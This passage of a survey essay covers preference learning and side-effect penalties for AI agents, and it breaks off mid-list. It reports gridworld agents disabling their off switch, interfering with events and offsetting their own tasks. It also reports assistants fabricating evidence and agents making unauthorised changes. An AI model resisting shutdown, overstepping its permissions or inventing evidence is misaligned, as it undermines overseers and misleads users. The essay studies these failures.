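Researchers often get likelihoods from a model called Boltzmann rationality. The model, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is utility and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$ and two options, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a utility advantage of about 2.2. The model allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as habits. A robot that relied on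 it would therefore have no third column. After the baker had refused both the loaf and the machine, the robot would be 99% sure that the baker values baking, whereas the fuller calculation gives 55%.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) was an early attempt to infer an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together, using a few choices in simple grid worlds. Those choices often fitted several explanations, and people who judged the same cases also found more than one explanation plausible.

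### Why more watching does not settle it

Adding explanations creates a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns that reward into a policy, biases included. Even someone who observes the person perfectly learns only the policy $\pi$, and any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains it. Three such pairs exist for every policy, and for the baker they are:

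1. A reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. The baker wants nothing and bakes from habit.
2. A reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. The baker values each act of baking for itself.
3. The negative of that reward, with a planner that always picks the worst action. The baker hates baking and perversely does it every day.

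The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above need only a few extra lines once the policy is there, which puts them close to the minimum. A sensible account of a human being, with real goals and real biases, contains more information than the policy and so takes a longer program. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined exactly what that is.)

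The baker's "yes" to the lesson is evidence of a preference for baking over habit as the explanation only because the table gives a habitual baker a 10% chance of accepting. A planner that reproduces the baker's policy, including the "yes", predicts that answer perfectly. The 10% comes from general knowledge about people, whose habits seldom cover things they have never done. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. An AI could presumably learn them too, but not from watching the baker alone.

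Suppose now that the robot knows exactly how rational the baker is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would still fit the same data, even if the data were unlimited. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Let the baker go from flour to dough to loaf, with a discount factor of 0.9. One reward function pays 10 for getting a loaf by any route. Another pays 3.6 for kneading the flour into dough and 6 for baking the dough. Starting from flour, baking is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the first and $3.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 9$ under the second. The second function comes from the first by *potential shaping*,

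$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with $\Phi = 4$ for dough and 0 for flour and loaf. It also charges 4 for throwing the dough away, and it still pays 10 for a free loaf, so under both functions the baker should take the free loaf and stop kneading. A robot that had learned the second function might conclude that the baker enjoys kneading, and it would be wrong. A reward attached to a step is not yet evidence of a process preference.

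Other ambiguity is more serious. If loaves come only from baking, the reward a baker would get from having a loaf without baking it can't be inferred from watching the baker, however long the watching lasts. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When rewards may depend on the next state, a reward function can fit the observed behaviour as well as the true one and still take any values where a new environment works differently, as the kitchen would if it had a free loaf. Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments let a learned reward carry over to new ones even if the reward itself remains partly unknown. In the baker's case, varying the environment means offering new choices, such as a free loaf.

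A utility function also can't record that a person values one thing because of another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record only that she values both. This is a fair criticism of a function that scores vaccination and health separately. A function that scores combinations of process and outcome does better, since it can show that the baker values baking as much when it produces no bread as when it does, but someone still has to observe or ask about those combinations.

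### Reading preferences off the state of the world

Observing people takes time, and a newly delivered robot has seen nothing yet. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that it can still learn from the room it arrives in. Alice has been walking about in a room with a vase on the floor. She tells the robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. But the vase is intact, so Alice has probably been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works like this:

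1. It describes each state by features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight. The reward is the weighted sum, $r(s) = \theta^{T} f(s)$.
2. For given weights, it works out how a noisily rational Alice would have acted during the $T$ steps before the robot arrived.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state $s_0$:
$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$
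4. It adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible.
5. The robot acts on these weights together with the reward for its assigned task.

The longer Alice has been acting in the room, the stronger the evidence an intact vase provides that she cares about it. Suppose that she has crossed the room ten times, and that on each crossing she would have a 50% chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it and a 1% chance if she did. The vase would survive all ten crossings with a probability of 1 in 1,024 if she didn't care and about 90% if she did. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she cares, whereas after a single crossing it would be only about twice as likely.

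The robot did avoid the vase. In another test, it found two apples in a basket that had started out empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. The inferences weren't always right. When one battery was missing and a toy train was running, the algorithm concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. But the robot avoided the vase if it was unsure where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method would miss the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there.

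The original algorithm had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state, guessing which action led to it and what state came before. Their algorithm then simulates forwards from those guessed pasts, using its current reward weights, and compares the features of the two sets of runs. If the current weights reward smashing vases, the forward runs contain broken vases and the backward runs don't, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

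The method learned to balance a simulated running animal on its front leg fairly well from a single snapshot of that pose. It did less well at ordinary running. Given ten snapshots of running forwards, it scored 6,917 on average, compared with 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward and 6,245 for one trained on a crude rule that only rewarded looking like the snapshots. For running backwards, the crude rule led to a much higher score than the method did, 12,829 compared with 7,917.

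Both algorithms define reward over states. Suppose Alice fills her basket because she likes picking apples. The basket looks the same as if she only wanted the fruit, so the robot learns to value apples in baskets and picks them all before she gets outside. In the kitchen, it would learn to value loaves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the problem by treating the observed state as a choice people made and interpreting it as an even mixture of all the pasts that could have led there. If the state contains a loaf, that mixture includes both pasts in which someone kneaded it by hand and pasts in which a machine made it.

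Lindner and colleagues mention models whose states encode earlier observations. A reward over such states could depend on how the loaf was made, much as the reward from a reward machine depends on the machine's memory, but only if the robot had watched somebody make the loaf.

The present state does contain some evidence about processes. Sealed ballot boxes and a law on recounts make little sense unless a town's people want the votes to decide the winner. The same reasoning could apply to this evidence if "the winner depends on the votes" were one of the features, but a designer would have to supply that feature because neither algorithm would find it in a snapshot.

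### Judging clips of behaviour

Comparisons look more promising, because people can judge the behaviour itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watch two short clips and pick the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

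$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the total reward that perfect play could still earn from state $s$. Their example involves two clips of a car near a brick wall, here with invented numbers:

| Clip | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops before the crash | 10 | 0 | −50 | 60 |
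| Car swerves away from the wall and scrapes it | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, but almost anyone would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards expressed in dollars, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Regret predicted their answers modestly better than summed reward did, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing.

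Regret also has a theoretical advantage, because Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, whereas comparisons based on sums of reward may not. For example, suppose a game deducts 1 point per step until the player reaches a goal. If the reward is changed to *plus* 1 per step, the best strategy is to avoid the goal forever. But the change adds the same amount to the sums for any two clips of equal length, so a model based on sums predicts the same comparisons under both rewards.

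According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the summed-reward model always assumes that people judge outcomes. The regret model mostly captures how good decisions are as a means to reward, which is different from capturing preferences over processes. Suppose that a town's reward depends only on whether the more popular candidate takes office. If a clerk invents a tally that happens to be right, the general version of regret, which averages over luck, still counts the decision as bad. But a robot that skips the count and relies on perfectly accurate opinion polls takes no risk, so its regret is zero. If citizens object to the robot, regret can represent their preference only if the reward function already values the count.

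### Preference data as an experiment

Language models learn from similar comparisons between written answers. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analysed these data like a medical trial, with the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict the unobserved choice the same person would have made between other answers. This works if the people who see one kind of answer don't differ systematically from those who see another, and if every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing.

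Daily baking breaks the second condition, since baking and fresh bread always appear together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a milder case with answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They made the true reward one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then tested the trained models on new answers in which one quality tended to appear without the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9. On answers like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so ordinary testing would have missed most of the drop.

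The first condition fails when people's aims affect both what they ask and how they judge. If the robot offers lessons only to subscribers of a baking magazine, it will overestimate how many bakers want them. In a simulation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had some raters judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, with each group writing its own type of prompt. When aim and prompt type always matched, all three of their models scored below 55% accuracy on the other group's prompts. Separating the two aims inside the model helped only when the training data included some overlap between the groups' prompt types.

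They recommend deliberately changing one feature at a time and asking people for their reasons. The free loaf is an example of such a change, because it supplies the bread and removes the need to bake. This explains why one unusual offer can reveal more about a person's preferences than a thousand ordinary mornings of baking. However, these changes can't reveal a preference about something the rater never sees. For example, a rater shown two identical research summaries can't tell which was based on careful reading and which on guesswork.

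### Asking people directly

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked people how they want work to be done. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where an AI does the whole task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. The study covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, according to *From Tool to Agent* (2026). A single scale may not capture these preferences, because *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge separately how much of the work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved and who should have the final say. For example, the baker might be happy to let a machine knead the dough but insist on choosing the recipe.

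Such answers don't show why people want to be involved. A worker who chooses H5 may enjoy the task or may expect the AI to do it badly. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to the test with the identical loaf. With performance held constant, participants in a game strongly preferred an AI partner with adjustable behaviour over one with hidden settings. But they also rated the adjustable partner as more effective, so some may have believed they were getting better results.

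Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how much accuracy people would give up for a worker's enjoyment. They asked 800 people to act as managers and assign each task to an AI or a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the work. In the first experiment, about 35 points of enjoyment on a 100-point scale made up for 10 percentage points of accuracy. In the second, the enjoyment needed to make up for the same loss of accuracy rose from 30 points when the stakes were low to 61 when they were high. Participants generally gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving someone a pleasant one.

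Collins and colleagues also gave the task to 21 language models, and most of them responded far more strongly to the stakes than the human participants did. When the stakes were high, five models never put the worker's enjoyment ahead of accuracy. A company that left such decisions to a model could therefore get a different balance than its managers would choose. Enjoyment is an effect of the work, though, so the experiment concerns the procedural utility of someone other than the decision-maker. Participants also learned from the instructions how much the worker enjoyed the work, whereas a real manager would have to find out.

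An assistant could instead learn such preferences from conversation. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) collected three months of dialogues between two knowledge workers and their AI assistants, and looked for corrections that implied a lasting standard. For example, one user redirected a product analysis from market shares to who uses the product and how, then asked about a different product six weeks later without repeating the correction. In 66 such cases, Yang and Liu tested whether three models would apply the earlier standard when shown the earlier dialogue or a summary of the preference. Scores for applying the standard, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose by 0.20 with the dialogue and 0.24 with the summary.

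Users probably care about most of these standards as a means to better answers. As a side effect, the share of answers with fabricated evidence rose from 5.8% to about 10% in both conditions, although one of the three models showed no such increase. In Yang and Liu's examples, the answer contained the kind of specific evidence that the user's standard called for, but nothing in the available material supported it. This matters to anyone who wants an AI to respect a process, because users who wanted claims based on evidence got claims that only appeared to be.

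## Penalties for disturbing the environment

Learning which processes people care about requires evidence that a designer may not have. A simpler idea is to build an AI that changes as little as possible while doing its job, so that most of what people value stays as it was. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, argues that this should help because the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

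A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. AI researchers have known a version of this difficulty since 1969 as the frame problem, which is how to state everything that an action does not change. A side-effect penalty replaces the list with one general term for changes that the task did not need:

$$\text{total reward} = r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

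Here $r$ is the reward for the task and $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state that the actual state is compared to. The *deviation measure* $d$ quantifies the difference between the two, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for walking straight through a vase, 9 for walking round it, and 10 for making an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5. If the penalty is the deviation multiplied by a weight of 4, breaking either loses the robot 2 points. The robot then walks round the vase, because that scores 9 rather than 8, but still makes the omelette, because that scores 8 and not making it scores 0. Any weight between 2 and 20 has the same effect. A ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

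### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the AI's starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. Each time the agent acts, the belt moves a dish one square closer to a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With no penalty, it leaves the dish alone most of the time. With a penalty for making states unreachable that were reachable from the starting state, it knocks the dish off the belt, because states in which the sushi still exists become unreachable once the diner eats it.

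This is *interference*, in which the agent stops a change it did not cause because its penalty counts that change against it. The dish was on its way to someone who wanted to eat it, so to keep it, the agent has to break the process that put it there. Similarly, if Ana is mayor when the AI starts work and Boris is about to beat her in an election, Boris taking office would be a departure from the starting state, and the AI has a reason to prevent it. Even the movement of a clock's hands is a departure. Keeping a state fixed conflicts with keeping a process working whenever the process is supposed to change the state.

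The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner still eats the sushi in that world and Boris still wins, so the agent has no reason to step in. However, this baseline creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with a vase on a belt. The vase will smash at the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would soon be in pieces, so an intact vase can then count as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase safely on the floor, it ends up with 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase smashes three steps later, the penalties stop and the agent ends up with 50 − 3 = 47 points.

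*Offsetting* is when an agent undoes the good effect of its own task to return to the baseline. To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline* in *Conservative Agency* (2019). This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it does so. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe on the floor, so the baseline includes a safe vase and the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

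On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will smash whatever the agent does next, so the baseline for the next step already includes the smash. Researchers address this by adding *inaction rollouts*, which simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both. The vase smashes only in the future where the agent drops it, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

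Rollouts fail when an agent could still prevent the delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The rollout assumes that the agent stands idle after opening the door, so the agent immediately receives a penalty for the broken vase, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door and leaves for the shop. Under the inaction baseline the vase is still intact, so the agent would close the door.

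Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action, but in this case people want it to. The stepwise baseline removes both desirable and undesirable offsetting, while the inaction baseline allows both.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a self-driving car that did nothing would crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car judged against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. One could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but then somebody has to choose a sensible default for each kind of task.

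### What each baseline assumes

The case for leaving the world alone depends on the world being arranged to suit people. Turner and colleagues note that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how it came to be arranged that way. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already put things where they wanted them when the agent arrived. This assumption is reasonable for a tidy living room, and it let Shah and colleagues' robot learn about Alice's wishes from her unbroken vase. It is wrong for a restaurant, where the food is meant to move.

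The inaction baseline assumes that the way things would have developed without the agent suits people. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, for example, the belt, the cooks and the diners would together have produced a good evening. The stepwise baseline also assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent. If a cleaning robot moves a chair, a diner may sit in it or a waiter may move it back. The robot should accept the new arrangement rather than keep steering towards the evening that would have happened without it.

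The inaction and stepwise baselines are therefore already partly about processes. Neither describes the restaurant's way of working, but both protect it by letting it run. They also protect processes that work badly, such as the election in which the clerk keeps forged ballots in case Boris wins. If the AI does nothing, the clerk's plan goes ahead, so the forged result is part of the baseline and stopping the clerk is a deviation from it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe or good, because it is only meant to separate the effects the agent causes from those it doesn't.

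### Measuring the deviation

A deviation measure could simply count how many things differ from the baseline. But moving a chair and burning it would then look much the same, although anyone can move the chair back. Most proposals therefore look at what the agent could still bring about. Let $R(x; y)$ be the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

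where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. If it equals 1, reachability is just the highest probability of ever getting there.

The simplest measure of this kind is *unreachability*, which is how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

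*Relative reachability* compares the two states as starting points for going anywhere at all. Number all the possible states $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The measure is the average loss of reachability across them, ignoring any gains:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big).$$

Imagine a room with four places to stand and two vases, each either intact or broken. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The agent can walk anywhere and can break vases but not mend them. In the baseline, both vases are intact, so all 16 states are reachable. After the agent breaks one vase, it can never again reach the 8 states in which that vase is intact. Once both are broken, only the 4 states with two broken vases remain. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the measures are:

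| Vases broken | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when the agent breaks the first vase. If the agent has to break something for its task, such as eggs for an omelette, the penalty then gives it no reason to be careful with anything else. Relative reachability does better, but each broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room full of vases, the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states people care about and giving those states more weight. That could help, but the penalty was supposed to save designers from having to learn what people care about.

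Reachability describes the *agent's* options, which is a further problem for anyone who cares about processes. Suppose an AI takes over a town's vote count and can now announce any winner. It can still reach every state with Ana as mayor and every state with Boris as mayor, perhaps faster than before. If it could also restore the old count whenever it chose, relative reachability would register no loss, even though the voters no longer decide who wins.

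*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, does better here. Designers give the agent a set of extra goals, each with its own reward function $R_i$. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. For example, suppose the extra goals are to put flowers in the first vase, to put flowers in the second and to stand by the window, and the agent could earn a reward of 10 for each. Breaking the first vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the other two at 10, so the penalty is 10/30, or about 0.33.

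The bars in the formula mark an absolute value, so the agent is penalized as much for becoming more able to achieve a goal as for becoming less able. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve. A measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize this, whereas attainable utility penalizes it heavily. The same reasoning applies to the AI that takes over the vote count, at least if some of the extra goals depend on who is mayor. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements people would welcome.

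### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. Besides the worlds with the sushi and the rescued vase, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner is quickest but leaves it permanently stuck. Pushing it aside takes slightly longer, but the agent can still move it afterwards. The results in the table use discounting, and relative reachability counts only losses.

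| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

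An unreachability penalty measured from the starting state passes the sushi test only by accident. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can't return to the starting state. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum, and the agent behaves as if it had none. The penalty fails the box test for a related reason. After either push, the agent can't put everything back exactly as it was, so both pushes get the same penalty and the agent takes the quicker one.

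Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline also passed all three tests, as did relative reachability with the inaction baseline and no discounting. Under the latter penalty, an agent that has rescued a vase has nothing to offset, because it can still smash the vase later and so has lost no options. But this penalty ignores every reversible change, however inconvenient. In a further test, agents with this penalty disabled their off switch.

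Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests, involving a crate, a person walking up and down, an off switch, a vase on a belt and a pallet moving towards a person. Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five. The agent failed some tests when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. It blocked the pallet and disabled the switch when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back on the belt with the inaction baseline. It also disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses.

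The extra goals in these tests were random, and in the crate world five were enough. Random goals have nothing to do with crates, but getting a crate stuck makes many of them harder at once. This is the best evidence for the basic idea that an agent can preserve what people want without knowing what that is. Still, each world had only one side effect to avoid, and the designers knew in advance what it was. The agent also never finished when the penalty's weight was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of achieving anything else, so the penalty for finishing was 1 before weighting, the same as the reward.

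### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that an agent's options matter to people because they may later want the agent to do something else, such as putting flowers in the vase. Their agent gets a bonus for how well it could do a future task it doesn't yet know. Each possible task $i$ is to reach some state $g_i$, and being able to do it is worth $\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps it would take.

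Used alone, this bonus reintroduces an incentive to interfere. Suppose the sushi restaurant has only two states, "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten", each equally likely to be the goal of the next task, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. If the dish is still on the belt, the "on the belt" task is worth 1 and the "eaten" task is worth 0.9, because the diner can eat the dish in one step. The average is 0.95. If the diner has already eaten the dish, the "on the belt" task is impossible and the "eaten" task is complete, so the average is 0.5. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus by keeping the dish from the diner.

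Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the real agent with a reference agent that has done nothing. The real agent gets credit for a task only once both agents could have finished it. When actions have predictable effects, each task is therefore worth the lower of the two agents' values. The diner in the reference world has eaten, so guarding the dish is now worth 0 for the first task and 0.9 for the second, an average of 0.45. Letting the diner eat is still worth 0.5, so the agent leaves the dish alone.

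This work also defined interference exactly. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the bonus left, some policy earns more than the default of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their filtered bonus never creates such an incentive in a predictable world, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Interference is harder to avoid when events are random. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one day in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on that day and protect the vase on the other nine. The agent therefore needs to know which kind of day it is, and it is unclear how it would find out outside a simulation.

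The exact method avoided all side effects and interference in the gridworlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest one. In that world, an agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. In the sushi restaurant, the agent using the network interfered in 64% of episodes without the reference agent and in 5% with it.

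### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have at most a few dozen states that matter. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect its score, but they are fragile, and the agent can disturb them just by walking up to them.

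In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), attainable utility preservation needed only one extra goal. The agent first explored at random and collected 100,000 images of its surroundings. Without any instruction about green cells, a neural network then learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the reward for the extra goal.

| Task | Reward compared with an agent without a penalty | Side effects compared with an agent without a penalty |
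|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty equal to the number of cells that differ from the starting state. In the task with red cells and the one with many green cells, this penalty reduced side effects more than their own method did, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. This result again shows the weakness of the starting-state baseline in an environment that changes by itself.

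It is not clear why a single, almost meaningless goal works so well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying things reduces what an agent can achieve for most goals, so any one goal can stand in for the rest. This doesn't explain the surprising results they got with four or eight extra goals, and they say they need to understand better what their networks had learned. They also tested the agents only in the worlds where the agents had trained. SafeLife's score uses the inaction baseline, comparing the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent, so it would count a helpful change to a green pattern as damage.

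### Objections to the whole approach

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that these penalties depend on the size of a change, although people care whether the change is good or bad. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between two reactions with the same output. One releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and the other 2 tonnes of poison. If the penalty depends on the mass of the waste, the AI prefers the poison to the oxygen at any positive weight. A very high weight makes it shut the plant down, but no weight makes it prefer the oxygen. Attainable utility could favor the oxygen if the extra goals included breathing clean air, but somebody has to know which goals to include.

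Small actions can also have large but meaningless effects. A robot that crosses a street may change the weather a month later. An AI that predicted such effects well would see that anything it did would lead to a very different world, so it would do nothing to avoid the penalty. The problem gets worse as AIs get better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues recommend Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of different states instead of two particular futures. The robot changes which storms occur but hardly changes how likely storms are. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no penalty that worked this way.

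The penalty's weight is hard to set safely. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. But suppose an agent stays idle at any weight of 5 or more, works safely between 4.6 and 5, and causes damage below 4.6. A designer who lowers the weight from 10 in steps of 1 would skip the safe range, going from an idle agent at 5 to a destructive one at 4. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious as the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

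Lindner and colleagues' treatment of offsetting is their most useful contribution to the question of processes. The rescued vase stays intact because the agent completed its task, and saving it was the reason for the task. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop. In a causal graph, the vase's survival is an effect of reaching the goal, and the draught from the door is not. An agent with such a graph could leave the effects of its goal alone and undo its other effects.

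Krakovna and colleagues' simpler remedy is to reward the agent for every moment that the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and may be large enough to make it ignore other damage. The causal remedy avoids these problems but needs a correct causal graph, and it remains unclear how to apply it to tasks without a definite goal. It also shifts the focus of the penalty to causal dependencies, which the agent has to know to decide whether to close the door. Mechanism preservation starts from the same kind of fact.

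### Language-model agents

Today's AI agents are mostly language models that call software tools to send emails, move meetings or edit records. Nobody can list all the states of an office, let alone compute which are reachable from which. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, takes a different approach with a benchmark called SABench. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. If $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes an agent makes during a run $\tau$, the side effects are whatever remains after removing the authorised ones:

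$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

The letters stand for "collateral damage". The explicit list $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user asked for, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains only bookkeeping changes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. A program replays the agent's changes and checks them against both lists, so no person or model has to judge the result.

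This design avoids the main problems with baselines. An agent makes an unauthorised change if it cancels a colleague's meeting to keep the calendar as it was, or if it finishes its task and then undoes it. SABench checks actions as well as the final state, so it also detects when an agent cancels a meeting and then creates an identical one.

Eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. Each task contains one of four traps:

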